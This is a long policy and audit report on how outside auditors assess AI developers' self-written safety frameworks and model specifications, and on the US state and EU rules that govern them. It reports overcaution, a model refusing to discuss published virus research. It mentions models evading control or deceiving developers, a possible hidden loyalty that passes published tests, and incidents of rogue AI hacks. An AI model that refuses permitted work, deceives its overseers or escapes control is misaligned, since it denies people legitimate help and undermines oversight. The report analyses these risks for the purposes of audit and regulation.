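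The 50% rule is easy to understand, but a reader may take a score of 49% to mean that the model is about half as dangerous as it could be, so the report should explain what the score measures. With these changes, the rule is a suitable criterion.

The clause about experts is worse. Readers learn almost nothing useful from it, because the developer complies whether it consults twenty experts or none. It is also incomplete, since it doesn't specify which experts, on what subject, at what stage, or what the developer will do with their advice.

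The clause is too vague to use as it stands. It fails ICAEW's check because a developer that took outside advice before every release and one that never took any could both truthfully report that they had followed it. The clause could still look reliable, because every auditor would reach the same conclusion, that the developer complied, when no evidence could show otherwise.

The clause also isn't neutral, because it can produce only favorable findings. Its wording is plain, but a reader who learns that an auditor confirmed compliance with the developer's provisions on outside experts will probably think that outside experts were involved. If they weren't, the report is misleading, and specially designed criteria that mislead users are unsuitable.

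The developer could fix the clause with one sentence promising to give the test results to two named outside specialists before each release and to publish any objection they make. An auditor could check whether the developer had done this, and the developer could fail. The developer would still be free to ignore an objection, but readers would know it had been made.

The five tests would remove promises that no company could break and require the developer to explain its numbers, which is more than critics of self-written criteria sometimes acknowledge. They would not establish whether 50% is low enough, which is a matter for an adequacy review. Another developer's limit of 20%, written with equal care, would also pass, and a limit of 80% might pass if the developer explained it candidly. The tests overlap with an adequacy review when the reader's decision is about safety, because the auditor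 then has to consider whether the limit has any demonstrated connection to harm. Considering that connection is still not the same as giving an opinion that the limit is right.

### What the auditor has to do about a bad clause

When a framework contains an unsuitable clause, the IAASB allows an auditor to report on only the parts of the subject that have suitable criteria, though the report may have to make clear that it doesn't cover the rest. The auditor could give an opinion on the 50% rule and leave out the clause about experts. But if removing the vague clauses left only the developer's staff training and record-keeping, the engagement would have no rational purpose, and the auditor should not accept it.

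If the problem is more serious, the auditor must first raise it with whoever is hiring them. If the developer won't change the criteria, the auditor must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless a law compels them to. Even then, they may not say that they followed the international standard. The Illinois law requires developers to hire an auditor but doesn't require any particular firm to take the work, so a firm that finds a framework unsuitable should normally be able to decline.

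If an auditor discovers defects in the criteria after starting work, the auditor must consider withdrawing. An auditor who continues cannot issue a clean report and must qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to give one.

These are strong powers, but the auditor must be willing to use them against a paying client. A developer that one firm turns down can approach another that reads the five tests more generously, or one that doesn't claim to follow ISAE 3000 at all. The auditor also needs enough knowledge to use the powers well. The standard requires the person in charge to understand the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion, and to check the competence and objectivity of any expert they rely on. For the weapons test, somebody on the team must be able to tell whether the questions cover the hard steps.

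The profession thus allows self-written criteria but doesn't presume they are sound. Before testing whether a developer complied with its framework, an auditor must independently assess the framework itself. If it would mislead the people relying on the report, the auditor must turn down the work or qualify their conclusion. An auditor who goes straight to the test logs has skipped a required step, even if they count the 98 answers carefully.

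## What does a clean report show, and what does it leave open?

An auditor may accept a developer's framework as suitable criteria, examine the records and find no breach. How much a reader can conclude from that clean report depends on how the auditor turned the framework's wording into checks, and on whether the reader knows how good the rules were.

### The case for compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues argue that developers should voluntarily commission compliance reviews, and they expect the reviews to change behaviour as well as record it. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Staff may also tell an outside reviewer about breaches they have not reported to their managers.

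The result is also useful to people who cannot see inside the company. For example, a firm that builds products on a developer's model may know little about how the developer tested it. Directors and senior managers know more, but not everything, and would normally get a detailed report. Employees on unrelated projects could read a lightly redacted copy under a non-disclosure agreement.

An audit's result can still be wrong. A reviewer who also sells the company consulting or model testing has a reason to be lenient. Employees may withhold what they know because they fear retaliation, gain financially from the next release, or are unsure what their confidentiality agreements allow. Candour also creates a legal risk for the company, since a review showing that it knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence. Withheld information makes a clean report more likely. Reviewers can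 also wrongly report a breach.

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit what reviewers see. One study cited by Homewood and colleagues counted 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But limiting access also limits what a review can rule out. In the paper's most minimal review, an accounting firm relies on material such as organisation charts, board minutes and interviews with executives, and the company then announces only that a review took place. In the most comprehensive one, AI experts join the accountants, the team also interviews ordinary staff and examines system logs and test results, and the public gets a summary. A company could truthfully describe either as an independent review of its safety framework.

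*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave its highest marks for external review to G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that promised annual outside audits of compliance. Anthropic, which also scored well, promised a review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Readers can at least see from that wording that a clean result would not assess outcomes.

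### Turning a clause into controls

The simplest way to test compliance is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it. This takes little work, and readers can match every grade to a sentence in the framework. But an ambiguous sentence makes the grade ambiguous too. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative", and a reviewer might have had to report that nobody could tell whether the company had respected them.

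Reviewers can get firmer answers by first translating the framework into controls, which are specific policies, procedures or technical measures that reduce a risk. For example, Homewood and colleagues break one objective, keeping a safety case accurate after a model is released, into five controls, each of which the developer either has or lacks. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.) For each control, the table adds what an auditor might examine and what would remain uncertain if the auditor found it in place.

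| Control | Evidence to examine | Left open by a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Two team members monitor the safety case | Job assignments and interviews | Whether they know enough to spot an error |
| The on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents | The procedure, and a past incident traced from start to finish | Whether the engineer would recognise a dangerous incident |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | A sample of complaints and the responses to them | Whether users report the problems that matter |
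| Staff review the threat model every quarter | Dates and minutes of the reviews | Whether the reviews consider new kinds of attack |
| Staff meet about the safety case after each release | Meeting notes | Whether anyone corrected the safety case afterwards |

An auditor can check all five activities on the checklist, and two auditors would probably agree on whether each is in place. If one is missing, the company also learns exactly what to fix. But the objective was an accurate safety case, and the activities are only things that ought to help produce one. A company could have all five in place while its safety case is badly out of date. Power described the same drift from the work to the paperwork in British public services. To test the objective itself, an auditor would have to compare the safety case with the latest evidence about the model, which takes much more expertise.

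Homewood and colleagues would have the company, or a firm it hires, design the controls, and either could start from the controls the company already has. The company may therefore write its own criteria twice, first in the framework and then in the checklist. An auditor who applied the five tests of suitability to the framework should also apply them to the checklist, because a demanding clause in the framework can become a set of controls that are easy to meet.

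Auditors usually test a sample of controls, so the result depends partly on chance. Suppose a developer has 50 controls, three of which exist only on paper, and the auditor picks ten at random. The auditor has about a 50% chance of picking none of the three.

A third method grades how mature the company's processes are. Homewood and colleagues illustrate it with a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. A company at level one does little or no forecasting. At level three, it forecasts consistently and its managers use the results in their decisions. At level five, its forecasts are as good as those of the best human forecasters. The company complies if it reaches a target level, often the third. The grade gives readers more detail than a yes or no, but whether the company complies depends on the target. In this example, a company doesn't have to track the accuracy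 of its forecasts until level four, so it could reach level three with forecasts that are consistently wrong.

### How a clean report changes the odds

A clean report can make a reader less confident that a company's rules are strict, even if the auditor makes no mistakes. As an invented example, suppose an auditor examines 200 developers, half with strict policies that would keep risk low and half with lax policies that would not. Strict policies are harder to keep, so 50% of the developers who have them comply, compared with 95% of those with lax policies. The auditor therefore gives clean reports to 50 developers with strict policies and 95 with lax ones. A developer with a clean report has about a 34% chance of having a strict policy, down from 50% before the audit.

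| | Clean report | Failed report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict policy | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Lax policy | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 145 | 55 | 200 |

For a reader who cannot tell a strict policy from a lax one, the chance that a given developer has a strict policy and follows it is 50 in 200, or 25%, before the audit. A clean report raises that chance to 50 in 145, or about 34%, because the audit has ruled out the companies that broke their promises.

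But a clean report lowers the chance that the developer's policy is strict, whether or not the developer follows it, from 50% to the same 34%. Developers with lax policies pass more often, so they make up most of those that pass.

This result assumes that developers break strict policies more often than lax ones. The opposite could be true if careful companies both write strict rules and follow them. If developers followed strict policies 95% of the time and lax ones 70% of the time, a clean report would raise the chance that the policy is strict from 50% to about 58%. There have been too few audits to know which pattern fits frontier AI. But any one company will find a lax policy easier to follow than a strict one, so a clean report would point to a strict policy only if the companies with strict policies were considerably more diligent than the others.

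A clean report is weaker evidence if the auditor misses some breaches. If the auditor in the original example missed one breach in five, 156 developers would get clean reports, and the chance that a given one of them had a strict policy and followed it would be 32%.

The calculation is different for an expert who has read the framework and can judge how strict it is. If the framework is strict, the expert starts with a 50% chance that the developer follows it, and a clean report from a perfect review raises that to 100%. If the framework is lax, the report only raises the chance from 95% to 100%, and compliance with a lax framework is not very reassuring anyway. Compliance reviews are therefore most useful to people who already know that the rules are good.

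Even an imperfect adequacy review can give other readers some of that knowledge. Suppose reviewers classify policies correctly four times out of five. Of the 145 developers with clean compliance reports, they would approve 40 with strict policies and, by mistake, 19 with lax ones. A developer with both a clean compliance report and an approved policy would have a 68% chance of having a strict policy and following it, twice the chance with a clean compliance report alone.

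### What a failed report shows

In the invented example, 50 of the 55 developers that fail have strict policies. Learning that a developer failed its audit therefore raises the chance that its policy is strict from 50% to 91%, but also shows that the developer did not follow that policy. Customers who switched from a developer that failed to one that passed would usually move to one with laxer rules, and might be no safer.

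Readers can still learn more from a failure than from a pass. Most developers in the example pass, so readers would expect a pass, and it changes the chance of a strict policy by 16 percentage points, compared with 41 for a failure. A failure is also harder to dismiss as flattery, because the company wanted to pass and its auditor had commercial reasons to be lenient.

Unlike a clean report, a useful report of a failed audit also describes an event that people can act on. It might identify a model that the company released before completing a required test, and give the release date. The board can then ask who approved the release, the company can finish the test, and a regulator can consider a fine. Readers can see that managers ignored a rule they had written themselves, without having to judge whether the test was a good one.

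Missing one quarterly meeting and hiding a dangerous test result could both count as non-compliance, and a reader who saw only the headline could not tell how serious the failure was. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could postpone some of its plans until it complies in a few key areas. Someone would have to decide in advance which breaches matter most.

### Testing a model from outside

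Behaviour specifications are the one kind of self-written criteria that outsiders can audit without the company's help, because anyone with access to a model can check how it behaves. They can't check in the same way whether a company held its quarterly meeting. OpenAI has made outside audits easier by putting its specification, the Model Spec, in the public domain and releasing test prompts, as OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains. Anthropic publishes a similar document called Claude's constitution.

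In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) carried out an early audit of this kind. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used GPT-4.1 to write scenarios and then prompts to test each one. They gave the resulting 2,360 prompts to 16 models and had other models judge the answers. Their main measure used each developer's own model as the judge, because they reasoned that a developer's models should at least satisfy its rules by that standard. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

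The researchers chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad answers, so these percentages don't measure how often the models comply in everyday use. Google's score is especially hard to interpret because the rules it was tested against came from a 2022 paper on a chatbot called Sparrow. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

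Developers now publish tests of their own. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's set of 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, which may have raised its score. The prompts are simple everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe caution against reading too much into the absolute scores because the test doesn't weight clauses by importance or by how often they matter in real use.

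Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview against its constitution and reported the results in the model's 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a release. An investigator model held about 1,000 conversations designed to distinguish behaviour the constitution calls for from what any well-behaved model would do. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the conversations on 15 dimensions. Mythos Preview beat earlier models on eight and tied with the next best on the rest. Its worst results included refusing to discuss published research on viruses, which shows that a model can depart from its specification by being too cautious. Anthropic acknowledges that a Claude grader may favour a model that reasons as it does, but doubts the effect is large.

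Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models from several developers against OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. For each rule they wrote four prompts, ranging from a direct request to one that pressed the model to break the rule. GPT-4o broke 71% of OpenAI's firm rules (those with words such as "must") at least once. On Anthropic's constitution, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the firm rules and a Claude Sonnet model broke 9%.

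GPT-4o predates that version of the Model Spec by sixteen months, so its failures are poor evidence that OpenAI ignores its current rules. GPT-5.5, released after that version, broke the firm rules on 32% of a smaller set of prompts, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. The two Claude models, which Anthropic did not build to follow OpenAI's document, broke them on 22% and 23%.

The study also found a version of the strict-and-lax problem. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with no connection to either document, scored 12.3 points higher on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec. Every other model in the comparison also scored higher on the constitution, so its rules, at least as the researchers extracted them, seem easier to satisfy. A ranking of developers by how well each one's model follows its own specification would therefore partly reflect how easy each specification is to satisfy. Testing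 every model against the same document avoids this, and outsiders can do it because they don't have to accept a company's choice of criteria.

### When the specification is at fault

A model can also fail because no answer would have passed. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to meet the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models, then checked five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec.

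All five failed on about 1% of a random sample of the requests, but on 5% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another. When the researchers read such cases, they found contradictions in the specification. For example, when a request for risky information has a plausible research use, the principle of assuming good intentions conflicts with the restrictions on harmful content, so a judge can find a violation whether the model answers or refuses.

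Contradictions between rules are hard to identify from models' behaviour alone. A failure may come from poor training instead, and if all the models resolve a contradiction in the same way, their behaviour may not reveal it. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the text itself. The researchers divided the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model search related ones for conflicts. For each conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which no response could obey both rules. It reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand.

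One of the five involves computer code. A user supplies code containing a syntax error, asks the model to add explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. One rule is that the model should not change anything the user did not ask it to change. Another is that code meant for use should normally run. Whether or not the model fixes the error, it departs from one of these rules. An auditor who reported either response as a breach would be blaming the model for a mistake in how the rules were drafted.

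Wording can mislead an auditor even without a contradiction. Ahmed and colleagues found that most models scored badly on a statement about preventing imminent harm. Some had explained how to perform CPR, which could save a life, but the statement called for disclaimers and generic advice, so the judges marked the answers as violations. The low scores made the models look dangerous, even though the statement was presumably meant to encourage such answers.

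When a rule's wording leaves room for interpretation, the verdict depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the same 5,000 answers, and one flagged 48% as problematic while the others flagged about 36%. Their agreement score was 0.42, where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is perfect agreement. One judge found nothing false in a home-schooling curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, while another found it inaccurate. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) argues that if changing the judge changes the outcome, the principles do not fully determine the decision.

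Such criteria partly fail the auditing test of reliability. When Rhodes and Singer changed judges, a single model's overall score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from zero to one, but the ranking of the models barely changed. A claim that one model follows a specification better than another is therefore safer than a claim that a model is 90% compliant. Scores will also be higher if the test consists mostly of easy cases. *VALCON* (2026), a benchmark of how consistently models apply values, found that several models were almost perfectly consistent on clear principles and much less so on contested ones.

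A clean result can mean little if the specification has gaps. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user in danger asks how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models passed because they refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, but the specification gave the judges no basis for rating those answers above a bare refusal.

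Outside testers also miss some things. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for content that the providers prohibit. They expect models to obey those rules unusually well, so leaving them out probably makes the models look worse overall, but some readers will care most about those rules. Chan adds that a developer is unlikely to publish a behaviour it would be ashamed of, such as a hidden loyalty to whoever controls the company. A model could therefore have such a loyalty and still follow every published rule.

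## What must a developer's safety framework contain by law?

California, New York and Illinois let developers decide whether to publish a behaviour specification and what to put in it, but require their safety frameworks to cover ten subjects. None of the three states sets a level of risk that a model must stay below. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more demanding because it sets minimums for security, outside testing and reporting, but it too lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

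### Who has to write one

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer needs a safety framework only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, uses the same two thresholds, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in its engrossed version, which preceded the final text. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model they release and may not mislead people about catastrophic risk.

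The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue test. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code, assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must find another way to comply with the AI Act.

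| | Framework duties begin | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois (SB 315) | 1 January 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
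| EU (AI Act) | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois law's framework duties start a year after the law takes effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the duties that start in January 2027 include filing a disclosure statement with the state and protecting whistleblowers.

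A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that needs a framework under the state laws. The AI Act would allow a €15 million fine for a company of that size. The state laws also have no rule for counting violations. If our developer released a model that broke its 50% rule and kept it on sale for 100 days, a court could find one violation or many. Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so enforcement depends on that official's priorities.

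### The ten subjects

A law can name a topic for the framework to cover and let the developer decide what to say about it, or it can require the developer to answer specific questions about its approach. It can also set a standard the developer must meet, such as a deadline or a minimum level of security. An auditor can measure the developer's conduct against a standard set by law, but if the law only names a topic, the auditor has nothing to measure conduct against until the developer writes about it.

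Every item on the state lists calls for a description, but some, such as the one on responding to incidents, do not specify what the description should include. The table below lists those as topics, though the line between a topic and an approach is a matter of judgement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which summarises the later, enrolled version of the Illinois bill, lists the same main subjects.

| Subject | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
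|---|---|---|
| Outside standards | **Topic:** incorporating national, international and industry standards | **Level:** a framework that is at least state of the art |
| Thresholds | **Approach:** how the developer defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses models against them | **Approach:** measurable tiers for each main risk, at least one of them not yet reached, with reasons |
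| Mitigations | **Approach:** how it applies safeguards in response to those assessments | **Approach:** which safeguards each tier would require |
| Deployment review | **Approach:** how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of safeguards when deciding on release | **Level, set by the developer:** no release unless the risk meets its own acceptance criteria |
| Third parties | **Topic:** using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards | **Level:** testing by qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
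| Security of model weights | **Topic:** cybersecurity practices | **Level:** protection against attackers of a stated strength |
| Incidents | **Topic:** identifying and responding to them | **Level:** a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal governance | **Topic:** practices that ensure the company follows its processes | **Approach:** who is responsible for managing and checking risk |
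| Internal use | **Approach:** how it manages risks from its own use of models, including models that get round oversight | **Level, set by the developer:** the same acceptance criteria as for release |
| Updates | **Approach:** what would trigger an update. **Level:** a review every year | **Level:** an assessment at least every 12 months |

The state laws do set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but these are separate from the framework requirements. Developers have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

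The American and European texts differ most on security. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The EU code requires a developer to plan for several kinds of attacker, including outsiders as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The developer must encrypt stored weights to a stated strength and check at least every six months who has access to them. It may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives. The state laws would allow a framework with much weaker security, as long as the developer followed it.

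The EU code requires outside testing by evaluators who have no financial or managerial dependence on the developer. A developer can skip this if its model is no riskier than one already assessed. It can also skip it if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. Under the state laws, a developer could probably write in its framework that it consults outsiders only occasionally. Its report on each new model would have to disclose how far outsiders took part, which might embarrass the developer but would not stop the release.

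In the EU's yearly assessment, the company itself must examine whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. The state laws require a yearly review but don't specify what it must examine.

Unlike the state lists, the EU code also requires something close to a behaviour specification. The developer's report to the AI Office on each model must set out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse to discuss.

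### An approach, or a detailed account

California and Illinois require a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. An approach can be a general intention, but a description of how a company handles something should cover what its staff do.

The difference could decide whether a vague clause is lawful. A California developer could argue that "we may also solicit external expert input", a sentence the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights criticised, describes its approach to third parties. A New York developer would find it harder to defend the same sentence as a detailed account of how it handles them. All three laws penalise a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, so in New York vague drafting might itself be a violation, even though no auditor could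 show that the developer had broken the vague promise.

New York's wording would also let an official reasonably demand the testing details that the one-line 50% rule leaves out. But the official could not use that wording to demand a limit of 30%, because it requires only a detailed account of the developer's practice, however lax the practice is.

The law doesn't define "in detail", and officials haven't applied the phrase yet because the law takes effect in January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law. It may also consider requiring developers to publish more information or send the office their frameworks. That power looks better suited to obtaining fuller descriptions than to setting limits on risk. Large developers must pay the office's costs, which should help it hire people who can judge what developers disclose.

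Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul complained that New York's original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The state amended the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, but New York's demand for detail is one of the differences that remain. Readers in other states may benefit from it, because a developer that publishes a single framework for the whole country will have to satisfy the strictest wording.

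### How close the EU comes to a limit on risk

The EU code sets out how a developer must decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. For each main risk, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide and why this keeps the risk acceptable. It then assesses the model, adds a safety margin, and may go ahead only if the model passes. If the model fails, the developer must take measures such as withholding the model, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

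The safety margin must allow for weaknesses in the tests, including the possibility that they did not reveal everything the model can do. A score of 49% against a limit of 50% leaves a margin of one percentage point, far less than the test's sampling error. The developer in our example would struggle to justify releasing the model with that score under the code, whereas the state laws require no margin.

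But the developer could offset the margin by setting a higher limit. If it set the limit at 60% and subtracted a margin of ten points, it would still release any model that scored below 50%. The margin makes the developer account for its uncertainty but doesn't determine where the limit should be. The code's glossary defines the acceptance criteria as those the developer writes into its own framework, so an auditor can't look up a fixed meaning of "acceptable".

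Two other requirements partly constrain the limit a developer can choose. One is that the framework must be at least state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond the industry's best practice. If careful rivals set their limits at 20%, a developer would find it hard to defend 50%. But this standard depends on what other companies and researchers have achieved, so it would be less demanding if they were all careless.

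The other is that the AI Office sees the developer's reasoning. The developer must send it the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it internally. By the time a model goes on the market, the office should normally also have a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable and a description of the conditions under which that justification would fail. The code doesn't require the office to approve any of this first. The code is still closer to Braithwaite's scheme than the American laws are, because an official will read the reasons for the 50% limit and can challenge them.

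Officials need expertise to challenge a developer's justifications well. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They praised its existing staff but said there were too few of them and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. An understaffed office might accept a weak justification if it was long and technical enough.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

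The state laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Before these laws, a company that ignored its own safety policy might have faced criticism or perhaps a claim that it had deceived customers. Now each state's attorney general can seek a penalty for the breach itself, even if nobody was hurt. The duty applies to the document the developer publishes as its legal framework, which in Anthropic's case is separate from its voluntary policy.

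A developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This gives limited protection. Our developer, whose model scored 52%, could raise its limit to 55%, release the model the next day, and publish the change and justification a month later. No official has to approve the justification, and the laws don't specify which version binds the developer before the change is published.

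A developer that loosened a limit shortly before releasing a model would find it harder to hide the change, because it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day of release. Anyone with a copy of the old framework could notice that the model's score was over the old limit. Under the EU code, the developer must also keep a log of changes with dates, version numbers and reasons, and send the updated framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. Neither system prohibits a developer from loosening a rule just before it would have applied, although under the EU code the new rule would still have to be state of the art.

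The state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements. A large developer may not make them about whether it follows its framework, and no frontier developer, large or small, may make them about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.

The ban on misleading statements about risk is important because it doesn't depend on what the company has promised. Suppose our developer announced after its 49% score that the model could not help anyone build a weapon. The developer might have kept every rule in its framework and still have broken the law, since the test doesn't support that claim. The attorney general would compare the statement with the facts, not with rules the company wrote. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect a developer that had sensible grounds for trusting a flawed test. It also does little about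 a developer that makes no definite claims.

Developers can redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, provided they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. They have good reason to hide questions about building weapons, but a developer might also hide the 50% limit, and the public could not then tell whether that limit was strict. European officials will see more of a framework than American officials, but the EU code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so the European public will often see less than the American public.

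### What the developer still decides

The state laws do settle which dangers a framework must address. All three share Illinois's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. They count a risk as catastrophic only if a model would contribute materially to such an incident in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
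- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A framework with only the 50% rule for the weapons test would therefore be unlawful. The developer would also have to cover cyberattacks and loss of control, which are much of what an auditor checking the criteria for completeness would find missing.

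The state definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a framework could leave out attacks in which a criminal directs the model step by step. The EU code covers models that make large attacks easier for people to carry out. It also requires developers to consider large-scale manipulation, which the state definition omits.

The state laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. If most of the danger test's 200 questions came from textbooks, the test would mainly measure knowledge that the laws exclude, and would reveal little about the unpublished steps that they cover. The developer could even cite the exclusion as a reason for setting a high limit.

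Within these boundaries, the developer chooses the test, the limit, the number of attempts the model gets, the safeguards that follow a high score, and whether such a score should delay a release. The state laws require the developer to describe how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate when deciding to release a model, but they don't prohibit a release if the review finds the safeguards inadequate. Only the framework can prohibit that release, so if it doesn't, the developer can go ahead without breaking a promise to hold the model back.

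Outside standards could eventually narrow this freedom. The first item on each state's list requires the developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a recognised body published a limit for weapons tests, our developer would have to address it in some way, but the law doesn't clearly oblige it to adopt any particular standard.

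The states also differ in how much of the law their agencies are asked to review. California's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations about which models and companies the law should cover, but not about what a framework must contain. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of its law from 2028, and the engrossed Illinois bill would give a state agency the same task from 2029. Those reports would be a natural place to propose turning the better developers' limits into legal minimums.

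### Enforcement and Congress

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over safety. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta had subpoenaed the company in September as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models, including one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

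Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, thought this was a mistake. The law defines a critical safety incident as one that involves death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A hack that exposed data but injured nobody would often fall outside this definition.

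The duty to follow a framework has no such minimum. If a developer had promised to keep models under test off the internet, and one escaped and broke into a website, the developer could be penalized for breaking its promise even if the damage was small. A company's own rules can therefore cover incidents that the legislature's rules do not, but only if the company has written a definite rule.

Following a framework is also not a general defence, because all three state laws leave a developer's other legal duties in place. A developer that had always complied could still face a claim that it had acted unsafely or deceived the public.

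Congress could replace much of this state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The engrossed Illinois bill would go further and let developers satisfy the whole Act by following an equivalent federal standard, if that standard also required independent audits. In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

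The state laws remained in place in early December, when Smith (2026) predicted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm elections would not end the patchwork of state rules but could lead to a federal standard. If that standard overrode the state laws, its effect on self-written criteria would depend on what replaced the state duties. If nothing did, frameworks would go back to being voluntary promises. If Congress instead imposed a duty of care, a court could consider whether a reasonable developer would have released a model that scored 49% on a test of dangerous knowledge, whatever limit the company had chosen for itself.

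## What will auditors decide under the Illinois law?

From January 2028, the Illinois law requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section, Section 10, requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects. It also imposes other duties, so the auditor must check more than whether the developer followed its own framework. The table below turns the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed into questions for an auditor.

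| Duty in Section 10 | Question for the auditor | Source of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Does it describe an approach to each of the ten subjects? | The law |
| Follow the framework | Did the company do what it promised? | The developer |
| Keep the framework current | Did the company review it within the year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days? | The law |
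| Report on each new model | Did the report summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators? | The law, though the developer decides which assessments to run |
| Inform the state about risks from internal use | Did the company send summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chose? | The law or the developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | Were the company's claims true or, if not, reasonable and made in good faith? | The facts |

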